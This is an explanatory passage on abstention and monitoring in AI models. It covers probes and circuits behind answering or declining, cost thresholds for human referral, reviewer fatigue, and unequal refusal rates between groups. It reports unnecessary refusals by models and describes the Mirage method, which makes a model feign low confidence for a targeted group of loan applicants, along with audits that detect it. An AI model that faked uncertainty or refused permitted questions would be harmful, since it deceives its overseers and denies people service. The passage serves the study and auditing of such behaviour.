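Vision-language models can already decline to answer in words, so a system might not need a separate monitor. He and Chen (September 2026) tested this in *From Knowing to Abstaining*. They collected 1,852 questions about ordinary photos, half of which could not be answered from the photo, and held out 300 for testing. They removed questions that a probe could classify as answerable or unanswerable from the wording alone, then used a second model to check the unanswerable ones against the photos.

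When asked the 300 test questions directly, eight open models declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When asked instead whether each question was answerable, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models identified 94.9%.

A drawback of asking first is that the closed models also rejected 31.6% of the answerable questions. If 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the closed models would correctly decline about 47 of them, but also about 300 that they could have tried to answer.

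He and Chen found that activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions even when the model wasn't asked to make that distinction. They averaged the activations for each group and took the difference as a direction. In one layer of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the direction computed from prompts that explicitly asked whether a question was answerable also separated the two groups when the model was just answering, with an AUROC of 0.90. They suspect that the signal has little influence on what models write because training rewards models for producing an answer.

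Their method, Rep2Act, makes the model commit to a decision first. One estimate that the question is answerable, P_H, comes from a linear classifier on the activations. Another, P_V, comes from the model's own probabilities for two decision tokens, "A" for answerable and "U" for unanswerable. The system combines them:

P = αP_H + (1 − α)P_V

With α at 0.5, this is the average. If P is at least 0.5, the system inserts "A" into the output. Otherwise, it inserts "U". The model writes its reasoning and reply after that token. Training widens the gap between the two tokens' scores. It also penalises the model if the reply is just as likely after the wrong token, so that the model learns to follow the decision.

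On the same 300 questions, the share that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen correctly answered or declined rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. The share for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen rose from 59.3% to 88.7%. Scores on three standard visual benchmarks fell by less than one point.

Much of this improvement is possible without changing the model's weights. LVLM-LP, an earlier method that reads the signal and leaves the weights unchanged, classified 87.3% of the questions correctly on the larger model, against 88.3% for Rep2Act. The larger model's activation classifier ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.918, but on its own it classified only 63.3% of them correctly, probably because 0.5 was the wrong threshold for it.

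The signal transferred poorly to two other collections of unanswerable questions, where Rep2Act's AUROC was only about 0.57. He and Chen emphasise that the small model's F1 score on one of them, 53.3%, was slightly higher than GPT-4o's. But if half the questions are unanswerable, a system that declines every question gets an F1 score of 67%. A company using this method would need examples of the kinds of missing evidence its own users run into.

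### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same gap inside text-only models. They used ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of questions, some of which had no answer or lacked the text needed to answer them. For each question, they compared the highest logit among tokens that start an answer with the highest among tokens that start an admission of ignorance, such as "I don't know":

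Δ = z_commit − z_abstain

If Δ is positive, the model is about to answer. Its sign matched what the model went on to write 97.6% of the time.

The last representation is a sum of contributions from attention heads and from MLPs, the small networks that process each token between attention steps. Δ therefore splits into one contribution from each component. To find which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on) and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them all in another. Most gates moved with the pressure. The components whose gates stayed closed in the first run or open in the second belong to what they call the commit-abstain circuit, which has a median size of 5.2% of a model's components.

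Components that favour answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that favour abstaining. On questions the models correctly declined, Δ typically grew until about 80% of the way through the layers before dropping. On questions they wrongly answered, the correction came too late or was too weak. Nguyen and colleagues then amplified one type of component at a time. Strengthening those that favour answering almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but strengthening those that favour abstaining, even a thousandfold, left many unsupported answers.

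The names of the two groups slightly oversimplify what the components do. Removing the components that supposedly promote answering turned 31.7% of refusals into answers and only 3.4% of answers into refusals. The gates select components whose contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so these components may help the model distinguish these questions more than they push it to answer.

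Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to choose between answering and abstaining, based on the contributions of the 16 to 64 components in each circuit. It chose correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ. The best earlier detector, which reads full activations, averaged about 79%. On two new sets of questions, the network beat the sign of Δ by 6.9 points.

Most of that improvement came from fewer unnecessary refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The reported averages imply that unsupported answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5% of unanswerable questions. For a system in which a confident wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a referral, the drop in unsupported answers matters far more. The developer could lower the threshold for abstaining, but this would lead to more refusals. The study does not examine wrong answers to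 answerable questions, which a monitor would also need to catch.

### What can follow an alarm

A referral to a person is usually the most expensive response. If a cheaper step costs k and corrects a share d of the errors, it is worth taking when

p > k / (C · d)

With C = 20, a second look that costs 0.1 and corrects half of the errors is worthwhile when p is above 1%, compared with 5% for a perfect reviewer. This assumes that the second look never makes a right answer wrong. If it does so for 1% of right answers, the threshold rises to 2.9%. A system can chain the steps, as in the agent that tiled a photo only after an uncertain reply, and send a case to a person only if p is still above 5% after the second look.

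The right response depends on where the information was lost. A crop from the original file can restore pixels that resizing removed. When a model finds evidence in a long document but fails to use it, copying the relevant passage into a short prompt can help. If a model's encoder gives two different inputs the same representation, rerunning the model won't separate them, but a model with a different encoder might. Two models built on the same encoder can agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is weak evidence. A human reviewer should receive the original photo, not the shrunken copy given to the model.

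Reviewers also make mistakes. At the 5% threshold, the model would have been right in 19 of 20 referred cases, and people who keep seeing correct answers may start approving them without looking. If this alarm fatigue means that a reviewer catches only half of the errors, a referral is worthwhile only when p is above 10%. At 95% recall, the lidar monitor's alarm would be on for most of a drive, leaving the driver little reason to respond. Operators could add some known errors to the queue to measure how many of them reviewers still catch.

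A reviewer's reliability can also change over a shift or a year. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) feed the expert's recent results into the deferral rule so it can send fewer cases when the expert is doing badly. They report better results than earlier learned rules on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. The method requires finding out fairly soon whether the expert was right, which in medicine can take months.

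### Who gets refused

A monitor rarely flags every group of users at the same rate. Suppose it flags 2% of cases from a group that makes up 90% of users and 20% of cases from everyone else. The overall rate of 3.8% looks acceptable, but people in the smaller group wait for a reviewer ten times as often. Distance scores are especially prone to this, because inputs from groups that are rare in the reference set look unusual. The monitor that flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations is an extreme case.

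Abstention can also raise overall accuracy while lowering the accuracy of the answers one group receives. For example, deferring AASIST's least confident verdicts would improve its overall accuracy, but for genuine speakers it would mostly remove correct verdicts and leave the confident wrong ones. Operators should therefore report coverage and selective risk separately for each group.

An institution could also create the imbalance on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them, so it labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a long review that many will abandon.

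They show how to build such a model with a method they call Mirage. Outside the targeted group, training is normal. Inside it, training pulls the model towards a nearly even spread over the C classes, with slightly more on the correct one:

t_correct = ε + (1 − ε) / C

With two classes and ε = 0.2, the correct class gets a probability of 60%, so the model still gives the right answer, but its confidence falls below any threshold above 60%. On a loan dataset, Rabanser and colleagues targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who were seeking home improvement loans. Accuracy for this group was 93.6% before and 93.7% after, so an accuracy audit would not reveal a problem. This is the reverse of silent degradation, since the model can still distinguish the right answer but its confidence is low.

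A calibration audit can reveal the manipulation, because predictions made with 60% confidence are correct much more than 60% of the time. On the loan data, the average calibration error rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but it was 11.4 points among predictions near the targeted confidence level. An auditor should therefore check the calibration error at each confidence level, not just the average.

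The lender might refuse to reveal its model, or show the auditor a different one. Rabanser and colleagues' audit therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove it computed the result correctly with a model it has committed to, without disclosing that model. For the loan model, this took 0.42 seconds per test case. For a face classifier, they estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of data per image, so a large audit would take a lot of time and data.

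The audit fails if its test data contain too few people from the targeted group. A poor result doesn't prove bad intent, since models are often badly calibrated by accident. The audit also checks only confidence, so if a lender abstained based on a distance score, it could leave a group out of the reference set and the audit would not detect it. To catch this, auditors would need to see the reference set, the threshold and the refusal rate for each group.
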